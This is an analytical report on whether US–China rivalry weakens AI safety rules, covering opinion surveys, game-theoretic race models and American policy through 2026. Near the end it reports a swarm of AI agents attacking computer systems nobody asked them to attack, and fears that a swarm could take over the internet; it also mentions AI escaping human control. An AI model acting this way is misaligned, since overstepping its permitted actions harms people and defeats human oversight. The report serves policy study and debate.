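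Even a perfect sample would not show what Chinese respondents meant by "regulation". AI rules in China include political censorship as well as testing and labels. Someone who agrees that AI requires regulation might be thinking of fraud, fake videos, job losses or posts that criticise the government. The 5.59 figure therefore does not measure support for safety rules in particular. A survey could measure that support better by asking about specific duties, such as outside audits or tests for whether a model helps people make weapons, as some American polls have done.

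None of these surveys sampled Chinese investors, so they don't show what those investors think of safety rules. The Chinese fund managers in the Aaj TV article talked about chips and the market instead.

### Does competition change which technologies people accept?

Yujin Zhang and Gary Ziwen Zu are studying how international competition affects what people in the United States and China think of new technologies. They theorize that people weigh economic benefits against national security. Advanced technology can bring economic growth, but it also creates a security risk when it comes from a rival country, so they expect people to be warier of it than of equally advanced technology from a domestic company.

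In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu test this by asking respondents whether the government should restrict or encourage the use of an AI or electric-vehicle technology. They vary how advanced the technology is and where it comes from. They planned to survey 2,200 people in each country, but their 2025 conference poster reports only a pilot with 199 Americans.

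The pilot participants were less willing to encourage foreign technology than domestic technology. Overall, their willingness did not clearly depend on how advanced the technology was. The poster's average scores suggest that they preferred technology from a friendly country to technology from a competitor, but its main regression suggests the opposite. With so few participants, the discrepancy may be noise.

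The full experiment could show whether Chinese and American respondents react to competition in the same way. It would still provide little evidence about attitudes to safety rules, because a person can want to restrict a rival's chatbot and leave domestic developers alone. Many people who make the race argument want something close to this.

### Do people elsewhere want lighter rules?

Governments outside the United States and China have also talked about loosening AI rules to help their industries compete. In April 2025, researchers surveyed 6,961 people aged 18 to 70 in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that people in all six countries did not want companies to develop AI without government restrictions, and wanted governments to decide when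 AI is safe.

When respondents chose three aspects of life that AI rules should protect, human rights came first in every country. Economic well-being came second in four of them, while people in Denmark and the Netherlands put national security second. Many people also chose technological innovation, most often in Japan, South Africa and the United States.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that citizens do not support the recent push for deregulation. But respondents also agreed that governments should regulate only high-risk AI systems. Someone with that view might support both strict tests for frontier models and less paperwork for ordinary software. AlgoSoc acknowledges that many people were ambivalent, and its article gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell how large the majorities were.

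People can seem much keener on innovation when asked a different question. In an international survey by Ipsos and Google, 58 percent put advancing science, medicine and other fields first, while 41 percent chose "protecting industries through regulation", according to Stanford HAI. That option was about protecting industries, whereas the rules in the seven-country experiment protected people. Medicine is also a more attractive goal than innovation in general. Both results can be accurate, and neither shows how people would weigh their own safety against new medicines.

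### Who leads, and whom people trust

People in many countries, including allies of the United States, think China is winning the technological competition. The London consultancy Public First polled over 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. Respondents in 11 of those countries put China ahead of the United States in AI, according to *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026). The United States was one of the four exceptions.

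Chen says at least 40 percent of respondents in Canada, Britain and France put China ahead. In *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, Constantin (2026) describes the same results as "a clear majority" in all 11 countries. Chen's figures fit better with China being only the most common answer, and many people being undecided or seeing no clear leader.

Among Americans, 51 percent said the United States was ahead and 24 percent said China was. In Pew's survey of the same month, far more people named China than the United States. Pew's extra answer options could lower both figures but would not normally reverse their order, so sampling or wording must also have affected the results. It is therefore uncertain whether most Americans think their country is ahead.

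More people distrusted China's AI models than trusted them, even though people saw China as ahead. Public First calculated net trust by subtracting the share of people who distrusted each country's models from the share who trusted them. Japan ranked first at +22, the United States second at +16, and China tenth at −8.

Trust in governments to regulate AI depends heavily on which countries a survey includes. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median across countries was 53 percent for the EU, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025).

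Pew asked again in 2026, this time in 37 countries. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and elsewhere trusted China most, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). CGTN, China's state broadcaster, covered the survey under the headline *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), but China led in only 12 countries and regions.

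A government that wants others to adopt its AI rules might find willing partners in those places. But in the 2025 survey, people who viewed the EU, the United States or China favourably were also more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Many were probably judging the country or bloc as a whole, since few people anywhere know what its AI rules say.

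## Why would rivalry between two governments weaken safety rules?

People in both the United States and China say they want AI regulated, but their governments might still loosen safety rules to get ahead of each other. Whether loosening them makes sense depends mainly on how bad a government thinks an AI disaster would be, and on how much of the harm its own country would cause or could prevent. Some beliefs would lead both governments to lax rules that neither likes, while others would lead each to keep strict rules even if the other gave them up.

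### A game with two governments

Suppose two governments each choose strict or lax safety rules without knowing the other's choice. They compete for a prize worth 10, which stands for the wealth, influence and military power that come from leading in AI. If both choose the same rules, each can expect 5. If only one is lax, its developers move faster, so it can expect 9 and its rival 1.

Lax rules also make a disaster possible, which would cost each country an amount L, whichever of them caused it. The chance of a disaster is zero if both governments are strict, 15 percent if one is lax and 20 percent if both are. Each government's expected payoff is therefore

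payoff = expected share of the prize − chance of disaster × L

The table gives the payoff for disasters of three sizes, in the same units as the prize.

| Own rules | Rival's rules | L = 20 | L = 40 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lax | Strict | 6 | 3 | −6 |
| Strict | Lax | −2 | −5 | −14 |
| Lax | Lax | 1 | −3 | −15 |

When L is 20, each government does better with lax rules whatever its rival does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if the rival is strict, and 1 instead of −2 if the rival is lax. Both governments therefore choose lax rules and get 1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had stayed strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and here it produces a race to the bottom.

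When L is 40, each government does best by copying the other. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Whether both governments are strict or both are lax, neither gains by changing on its own, so they can stay lax even though both would rather be strict together.

When L is 100, strict rules always pay. Against a lax rival they only just do, with −14 compared with −15.

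Going lax always gains a government 4 units of the prize. If its rival is strict, going lax also raises the chance of disaster by 15 percentage points, so strict rules are the better choice when L is above about 27 (4 divided by 0.15). If its rival is lax, going lax adds only 5 points, so strict rules are better only when L is above 80. Between 27 and 80, the better choice depends on whether the government trusts its rival to be strict. At L = 40, it should be strict only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be strict too.

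### What governments believe about the harm

No one knows the true value of L, so governments have to guess, and their guesses may differ. If one thinks L is 20 and the other thinks it is 40, the less worried government will be lax whatever the other does. The more worried one, if it realises this, does best by being lax too. One complacent government can therefore weaken the rules in both countries. Only a government that put L above 80 would stay strict, and it would still face a 15 percent chance of a disaster it had done nothing to cause.

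The incentive to weaken safety rules also depends on whether the harm crosses borders. Suppose L is 60, but each country suffers only from disasters that its own developers cause, and two lax countries are equally likely to cause one. A government facing a lax rival could then avoid a 10 percent chance of disaster by being strict. That is worth 6, more than the 4 units of the prize it would give up, so strict rules are always the better choice. If the same disaster would hit both countries, two lax governments would have no reason to change.

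*To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who move faster by skipping precautions but may lose everything they have gained. The risk is private because their competitors don't share the loss.

Rivalry is likely to weaken rules against catastrophes more than ordinary consumer protection, because a government that prevents a catastrophe bears the whole burden and gets only part of the benefit. A pathogen designed with AI, or a system that escaped human control, could harm both countries, while a chatbot that gives bad medical advice mostly harms its users.

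### What makes a race more dangerous

Real developers can choose how careful to be, not just whether to be strict or lax. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and many later models draw on it. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

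Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

The trade-off is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team also takes more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

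s = μ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because differences in capability then matter more than what a team can gain by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

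| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind will cut corners to stay ahead, so information about rivals' progress makes safety worse. There could also be many more than two teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most human mental work. Most are presumably far from the frontier, though, and a team with no chance of winning puts little pressure on the leaders.

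The model also assumes that the most capable team, after subtracting safety, always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They add a number m for how decisive a small lead is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

(Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) A lead of 0.1 gives a country a 73 percent chance of winning if m is 10, but only 52 percent if m is 1. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same gain in speed raises a country's chance of winning by more.

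Adding luck also changes the result about information. Countries can relax if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but they cut back on safety if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. Their example is the atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

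The country that is behind may be the more dangerous one. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that is behind usually waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up, but it will gamble on cutting corners if it is fairly close to the leader and very hostile to it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done. The experiment shows that people react to competition as the models assume, but governments have advisers, voters and armies that individual players don't.

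Stafford and colleagues also warn that making a technology safer can backfire, because governments may respond by taking risks they would otherwise have avoided. In the worked game, two strict governments have no reason to change at L = 40. If researchers halve every chance of disaster, the expected harm is the same as at L = 20, and each government gains by going lax. Once both do, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10 percent.

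### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

People who argue for racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that holds back is worse off whatever its rival does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this view as a formula in which each country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down alone is always less secure under this formula. But the formula leaves disasters out of what governments care about, so its assumptions guarantee that racing is the better choice. The paper's reason for leaving them out is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one.

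Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the disaster. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country speeds up by neglecting safety, both pay a cost c. Two countries that behave alike each have an even chance of being first, but a cautious country facing a fast one has a smaller chance, x. Speeding up against a cautious rival therefore gains

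(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If the gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in something like a stag hunt. With A = 10, B close to zero and x = 0.1, the gain is about 4, the same as in the worked game.

Abraham and colleagues find no case in which caution benefits a country facing a reckless rival, however large the shared loss c is, because both countries bear that loss in full as soon as one of them speeds up. If the rival is already racing, caution lowers a country's chance of winning and makes nobody safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even more pessimistic, concluding that when coming first brings a large advantage, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's calculation and both race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

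So these disagreements are partly about how much one country's caution reduces the risk of disaster when the other country is reckless. In the worked game, it lowers the risk from 20 to 15 percent. Suppose instead that each lax country had its own independent 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. Two lax countries would then create a risk of about 28 percent (1 − 0.85²), and one country could cut that by almost 13 percentage points by being strict. Strict rules would always be the better choice once L was above about 31, instead of 80.

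How far a country can reduce risk on its own seems to depend on the danger. If many models are in use and any of them could help a terrorist, making one model safer removes some risk. But if the danger comes only from the first superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the precautions of the country that loses the race to build it hardly matter.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that caution can make sense even when only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a disaster to be much worse than losing to a rival. In their model, states choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if they win (a figure based on surveys of AI researchers), and a moratorium that removes the risk but slows them down. A state that pauses can still win, so the "moratorium" works more like a strict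 safety rule than a ban.

Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and luck plays only a small part. In the model, both states race if they think a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses but to race if the other races. Above about 8.9 times, both pause. When luck plays a larger part, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed no longer guarantees victory.

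If one state's lead in capability is a little larger than the boost its rival could get from racing, then for some range of beliefs the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever happens. By the same formulas, that range runs from about 1.4 to 3.6. In this model, a country that is clearly ahead has less reason to loosen its rules than the country chasing it. This is a problem for the American version of the race argument, since Sacks and others say that the United States is ahead.

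Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race would also raise the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of AI. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. The argument is strongest if leaders fear disaster more than defeat, and some may not.

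### Races that last for years

Governments can also change course as a race goes on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster appears only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If this risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. If it is medium, both racing and a safe pace are stable, and if it is high, only the safe pace is. These results match the three cases of the worked game, and Fudenberg and Koh think their findings might also apply to the United States and China.

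Two rivals can both prefer caution and still fail to act on it. Suppose two firms would each raise their profits by 10 percent a year if both raced at top speed, and safety research moves at half that speed. If both slowed down to match safety research, their profits would rise by 5 percent a year, so both would prefer slowing down if racing carried a yearly disaster risk above about 5 percent. They might still race, because each could gain by getting ahead of the other.

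Restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can hide their progress. A firm that can conceal a more capable model for months can gain a large lead before its rival responds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that rivalry may itself cause such secrecy. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

Cooperation can be easier to sustain when AGI seems far away. In a repeated version of the game by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. If AGI probably won't arrive soon, these returns matter more than the final prize, so countries that earn more by being cautious have a reason to stay cautious. As AGI seems to get closer, the prize matters more and cooperation becomes harder to sustain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*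 (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### The people inside the governments

All these games treat a country as one decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limit of their model, and note that an American governing party is also playing a game to stay in power, with a presidential election every four years. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for the country, but officials count only a quarter of that loss because the disaster would probably happen after they left office. They would act as if L were 25 and choose lax rules whatever the rival did, although strict rules would always be better for the country.

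Companies within a country also race each other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for one commercial prize. When they race, they get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend that to 69 months. Restraint by a single lab would achieve much less. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast, because Gan fitted the model to an assumed racing speed and an assumed 75 percent risk. Still, the logic suggests that some companies might welcome a national rule that they would never follow alone.

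A domestic safety rule would not necessarily make the world safer if a foreign rival kept racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes how some domestic limits lower the leading country's own risk but raise global risk. They slow the leader late in the race, when its rival can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. The worked game excludes this possibility by assuming that strict rules always reduce the danger.

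Rules can also be weak for reasons largely unrelated to China. Abiri argues that the case for sacrificing regulation persists because it suits powerful companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who like simple stories. Weak rules in both countries would therefore be poor evidence of a race to the bottom. To show that rivalry was the cause, a researcher would need evidence that one government would have chosen stricter rules if it had worried less about the other country.

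### When safety also sells

The models assume that safety slows developers down. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected to this assumption in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, arguing that an AI system has to be safe in some respects to work in the real world. One that ignores instructions or leaks customers' data is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

If some of the measures that strict rules require also improve products, lax developers gain less. Suppose a lone lax government could expect 7 units of the prize instead of 9, and its strict rival 3 instead of 1. The game at L = 20 would then be a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma, because a government facing a strict rival would get 4 by going lax and 5 by staying strict.

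Companies have good reason to do safety work that customers will pay for, even without a law. Governments mostly need safety rules for precautions that customers won't pay for, such as checking whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon. A customer who wants help with accounting gains nothing directly from that test, so companies are still under pressure to skip it.

### When companies can move or sell abroad

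Governments can also weaken their rules because they fear companies will leave, even if they don't see the country the companies would move to as a threat. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union over its planned AI rules, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. If enough companies made such threats and governments believed them, each government might set weaker rules than the others to keep its industry.

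How well a company's threat to leave works depends on what the rule covers. A company can avoid a rule about where it trains its models by training them elsewhere, but it can avoid a rule about what it sells in Europe only by giving up its European customers. An American frontier lab is unlikely to move to China, given how both governments treat the technology. The pressure to weaken rules in these two countries therefore comes more from the fear that the other country's companies will win than from companies leaving.

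Selling abroad can instead lead companies to follow stricter rules, through the Brussels effect. Suppose a company earns 30 in a market with strict rules and spends 5 to follow them, so it stays. Following the same rules everywhere else would cost another 3, while building and maintaining a separate, looser version of its product would cost 4. The company saves 1 by selling the strict version everywhere, and people in other countries get its protections without their governments passing a law.

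Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, list five conditions that make this effect more likely:

- The strict market is large, and international companies serve much of it.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Its regulators are competent enough to write workable rules.
- Customers keep buying even if the rules raise prices or make products somewhat worse.
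- Making separate versions for different markets is expensive.

They thought these conditions held for parts of the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal. They expected the strongest effect on products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and a weaker effect on credit scoring, where companies tend to serve one region anyway.

The cost of making separate versions of a frontier model for different markets probably depends on the type of rule. Training is so expensive that a company is unlikely to do it twice, so a rule about how to train a model could affect customers everywhere. A rule that delays release is easier to confine to one market, because the company can release the model elsewhere first. A rule that requires safety tests falls somewhere in between, because the company can use the results in any country but only has to wait for them where the law requires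 it.

Governments may also copy foreign laws, and companies sometimes encourage them to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a global firm follows the strictest rules it faces, then lobbies other governments to adopt them because its spending on compliance has become a barrier to competitors. But it predicts that developing countries will choose between the European, Chinese and Indian approaches based mainly on the cost of adoption rather than on how well each protects people's rights. Competition to export rules can therefore favour rules that are cheap to adopt as well as strict ones.

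The pressure to match stricter foreign rules looks weakest between the United States and China. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU, so American law would do little to raise standards abroad. They expected Chinese rules to have little effect on products elsewhere, because companies often already make separate versions for China. They thought China might copy parts of the EU's law, as it had with other European laws, but probably not the protections against the state's own use of AI. If European rules raise standards in both countries, they could reduce the gap that each government fears, since American and Chinese companies selling in Europe would face the same requirements there.

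### Can talk of a race start one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the dangers of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The worked game shows how talk alone could do harm. At L = 40, a government that sees a 60 percent chance of its rival being strict expects a payoff of 1 from strict rules and 0.6 from lax ones, so it stays strict. If commentators then persuade it that the chance is only 40 percent, it expects −1 from strict rules and −0.6 from lax ones, so it loosens them. Its rival sees this and does the same, leaving both countries with lax rules although neither wanted to race.

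Talk has this effect only in the stag hunt, because both governments would be lax at L = 20 and strict at L = 100 whatever they heard about each other. But race talk can also turn one game into another by making the prize seem more one-sided. At L = 30, the governments are in a stag hunt. If they come to believe that a lone lax country would win all 10 units instead of 9, the gain from going lax rises from 4 to 5, which is enough to create a prisoner's dilemma.

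A government's actions can influence its rival, just as its words can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race, so racing is against its own interest. In a stag hunt, each government tries to guess what the other will do and looks to its behaviour for clues, so one government's decision to race can change the other's choice. The usual case for racing assumes that the rival's choice is fixed.

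There is little direct evidence that talk of an AI race changes what governments do. In an experiment by Zhang and Dafoe, a call to stay ahead of China made no clear difference to what members of the American public wanted. Officials may be easier to influence, since they hear the argument from technology companies, which push it "at every turn", according to Transformer.

Warnings about a rival can also be correct. If the rival has chosen lax rules, a government that ignores the warning at L = 40 gets −5 instead of −3, so it would be wrong to dismiss every such warning as propaganda. But a false warning is hard to correct once a government has acted on it, because the rival's response will seem to confirm it.

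## Has rivalry with China kept American AI rules weak?

Rivalry with China has weakened some American AI rules, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason they are weak. Its clearest effect came in May 2026, when Trump cancelled an order on AI security hours before the signing because it might get in the way of America's lead. Other decisions, such as the repeal of Joe Biden's AI order, probably had more to do with party politics. While the White House relied on voluntary promises, California and New York passed binding rules for frontier models.

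### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026). This requirement covered only the most powerful models, and most of the order was instructions to federal agencies. The policy database AGORA lists the order as applying mainly to the government (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

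Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. He cancelled dozens of Biden's other policies in the same document, including ones on climate and diversity. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform because, they said, the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the goal but also called for systems free of ideological bias. Rivalry was therefore one motive among several. The shock over DeepSeek was not one of them, because American tech shares did not fall until a week after the repeal.

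At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* reports that Vance also warned them against AI deals with "authoritarian regimes". The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China and 60 other countries and blocs supported.

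In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The change was smaller than the loss of the word "safety" suggests. Sheehan (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that the centre has worked directly with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing models for security risks.

The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July. Competition was the stated reason for almost everything in it. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan treats victory in the AI race as essential to security and the economy.

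Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* summarises the three orders Trump issued alongside the plan. One sped up the building of data centres and another promoted exports of American AI, but neither removed a safety rule. The third told agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality" first. This requirement has little to do with China and adds a condition for companies that want to sell to the government.

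Much of the plan was also less partisan than the repeal. A bipartisan group of House members, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, had made 89 recommendations on AI policy. Many match the Action Plan, including calls for better evaluations of AI systems and more computing power for researchers, according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026). The committee's Republican majority had an interest in stressing the overlap, but the parties evidently agree on much of AI policy and disagree more about binding duties for companies.

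### Congress and the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Supporters such as the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) defended the ban by citing the race with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, the argument about the race with China had failed to keep enough Republicans united behind the ban. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about state protections for children and musicians, and many Republican governors objected to Washington overriding the states at all.

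Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that justified preemption on the grounds that the country was in a race with adversaries. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, which only Congress or the courts can override.

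The two most important state laws for frontier models are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the most duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large frontier developers, with a similar threshold |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | Much the same |
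| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Legal status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's law also protects employees who report dangers. These are real safety rules, because a company that breaks them can be fined, but they are fairly light. Neither state requires a company to get approval or pass an outside audit before it releases a model. SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

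Most of the leading American labs are in California, so the argument about racing China and the companies' lobbying should both have had a good chance of blocking rules there. They may have helped to weaken the rules, but they didn't prevent them. Because the labs sell their models across the country, a safety plan written for California also covers much of what people use elsewhere.

### The order that Trump cancelled

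The order on AI security is the best evidence that rivalry weakened a federal measure, because its final text can be compared with a stricter draft. Under the draft, developers would have given the government access to new frontier models for up to 90 days before releasing them. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some people in the industry wanted 14 days.

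Trump called off the signing in late May. According to Sheehan, Trump told reporters, "We're leading China," and did not want the order to put that lead at risk. The version he signed on 2 June allowed the government up to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the change to business in its headline, and there are good reasons to think companies and investors played a part.

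One of those investors was David Sacks. CGTN reports that his intervention surprised White House staff, who had thought he supported the order. In public, Sacks said that winning the race meant clearing away "bureaucratic hurdles" from state legislatures and "woke" politicians in Washington, which combines the race argument with a partisan one. PPC Land quotes Craig McDonogh, who runs an advisory firm, as attributing the delay to pushback from the industry, including Sacks.

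These accounts are compatible. Investors who disliked the order for their own reasons may have talked about China because they expected that argument to persuade Trump. In that case, the order would have shrunk because of both industry pressure and the race argument, and nobody outside the White House can say whether industry pressure alone would have been enough.

The effect was also small. BGR found that the signed order differed notably from the draft in only two ways. It shortened the review window from 90 days to 30 and gave the Secretary of Commerce a role. The review was voluntary, so companies could refuse it whatever its length. Quaggin, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, reported that officials had considered making review compulsory. If they dropped that idea because of China, the race argument mattered far more than the shorter window suggests, but there is no public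 record of why they dropped it.

Even so, the order increased federal oversight. It was prompted by the hacking ability of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Besides the review, it set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can work together to find and fix software flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order. The Democratic senator Mark Warner also welcomed it, but complained that the administration was rebuilding what it had earlier torn down.

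Three days later Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced one that Biden had signed in 2024. An analysis from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, concludes that the two June documents kept to a policy of putting innovation first and regulating little.

The administration could be strict when it wanted to. That same month it blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two weeks because officials feared that people could get around the safeguards against hacking. Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the White House had to use export control law, since no federal law deals specifically with AI safety. A government that put its lead over China above everything else would be unlikely to have stopped a leading American lab from offering its best models. But officials may have feared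 that foreign hackers would get hold of the models, in which case rivalry would be a reason for strictness.

### Trump's answer to the call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

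The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

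Amodei did not reject the race argument. The plan kept export controls on China, and Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would allow time for safety work without the United States losing its lead.

Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, though he conceded that the government could add some guardrails. The Associated Press reports that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". On 14 September, in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a conference in Los Angeles, Trump called the concerns "a hoax".

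Trump therefore gave two reasons, and the second would be enough without the first. If disasters won't happen, a rule to prevent them is a burden with no benefit, even if China has no AI industry. Someone who took the danger seriously but still refused to slow down because of China would be better evidence of rivalry's influence. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, came closer to that position. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" but thought that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security.

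Sacks answered Amodei mostly without mentioning China. He argued that AI companies set the pace themselves, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He also called the proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic also had a selfish reason to slow down, he said, because it could face huge claims for damages if its products made a serious cyberattack possible.

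Anthropic does have a lot to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the same point from the other side of politics: the company was leading commercially and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit that applies to all companies tends to keep the leader in front. But Karpf concludes that the public should stop leaving such decisions to the industry, while Sacks concludes that the industry can be trusted with them. Self-interest is a reason to look hard at who writes a rule, but it is weak evidence about whether the rule would make AI safer.

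The advice to slow down unilaterally also has a weakness, since restraint by one lab achieved much less than a common rule in Gan's model of three labs.

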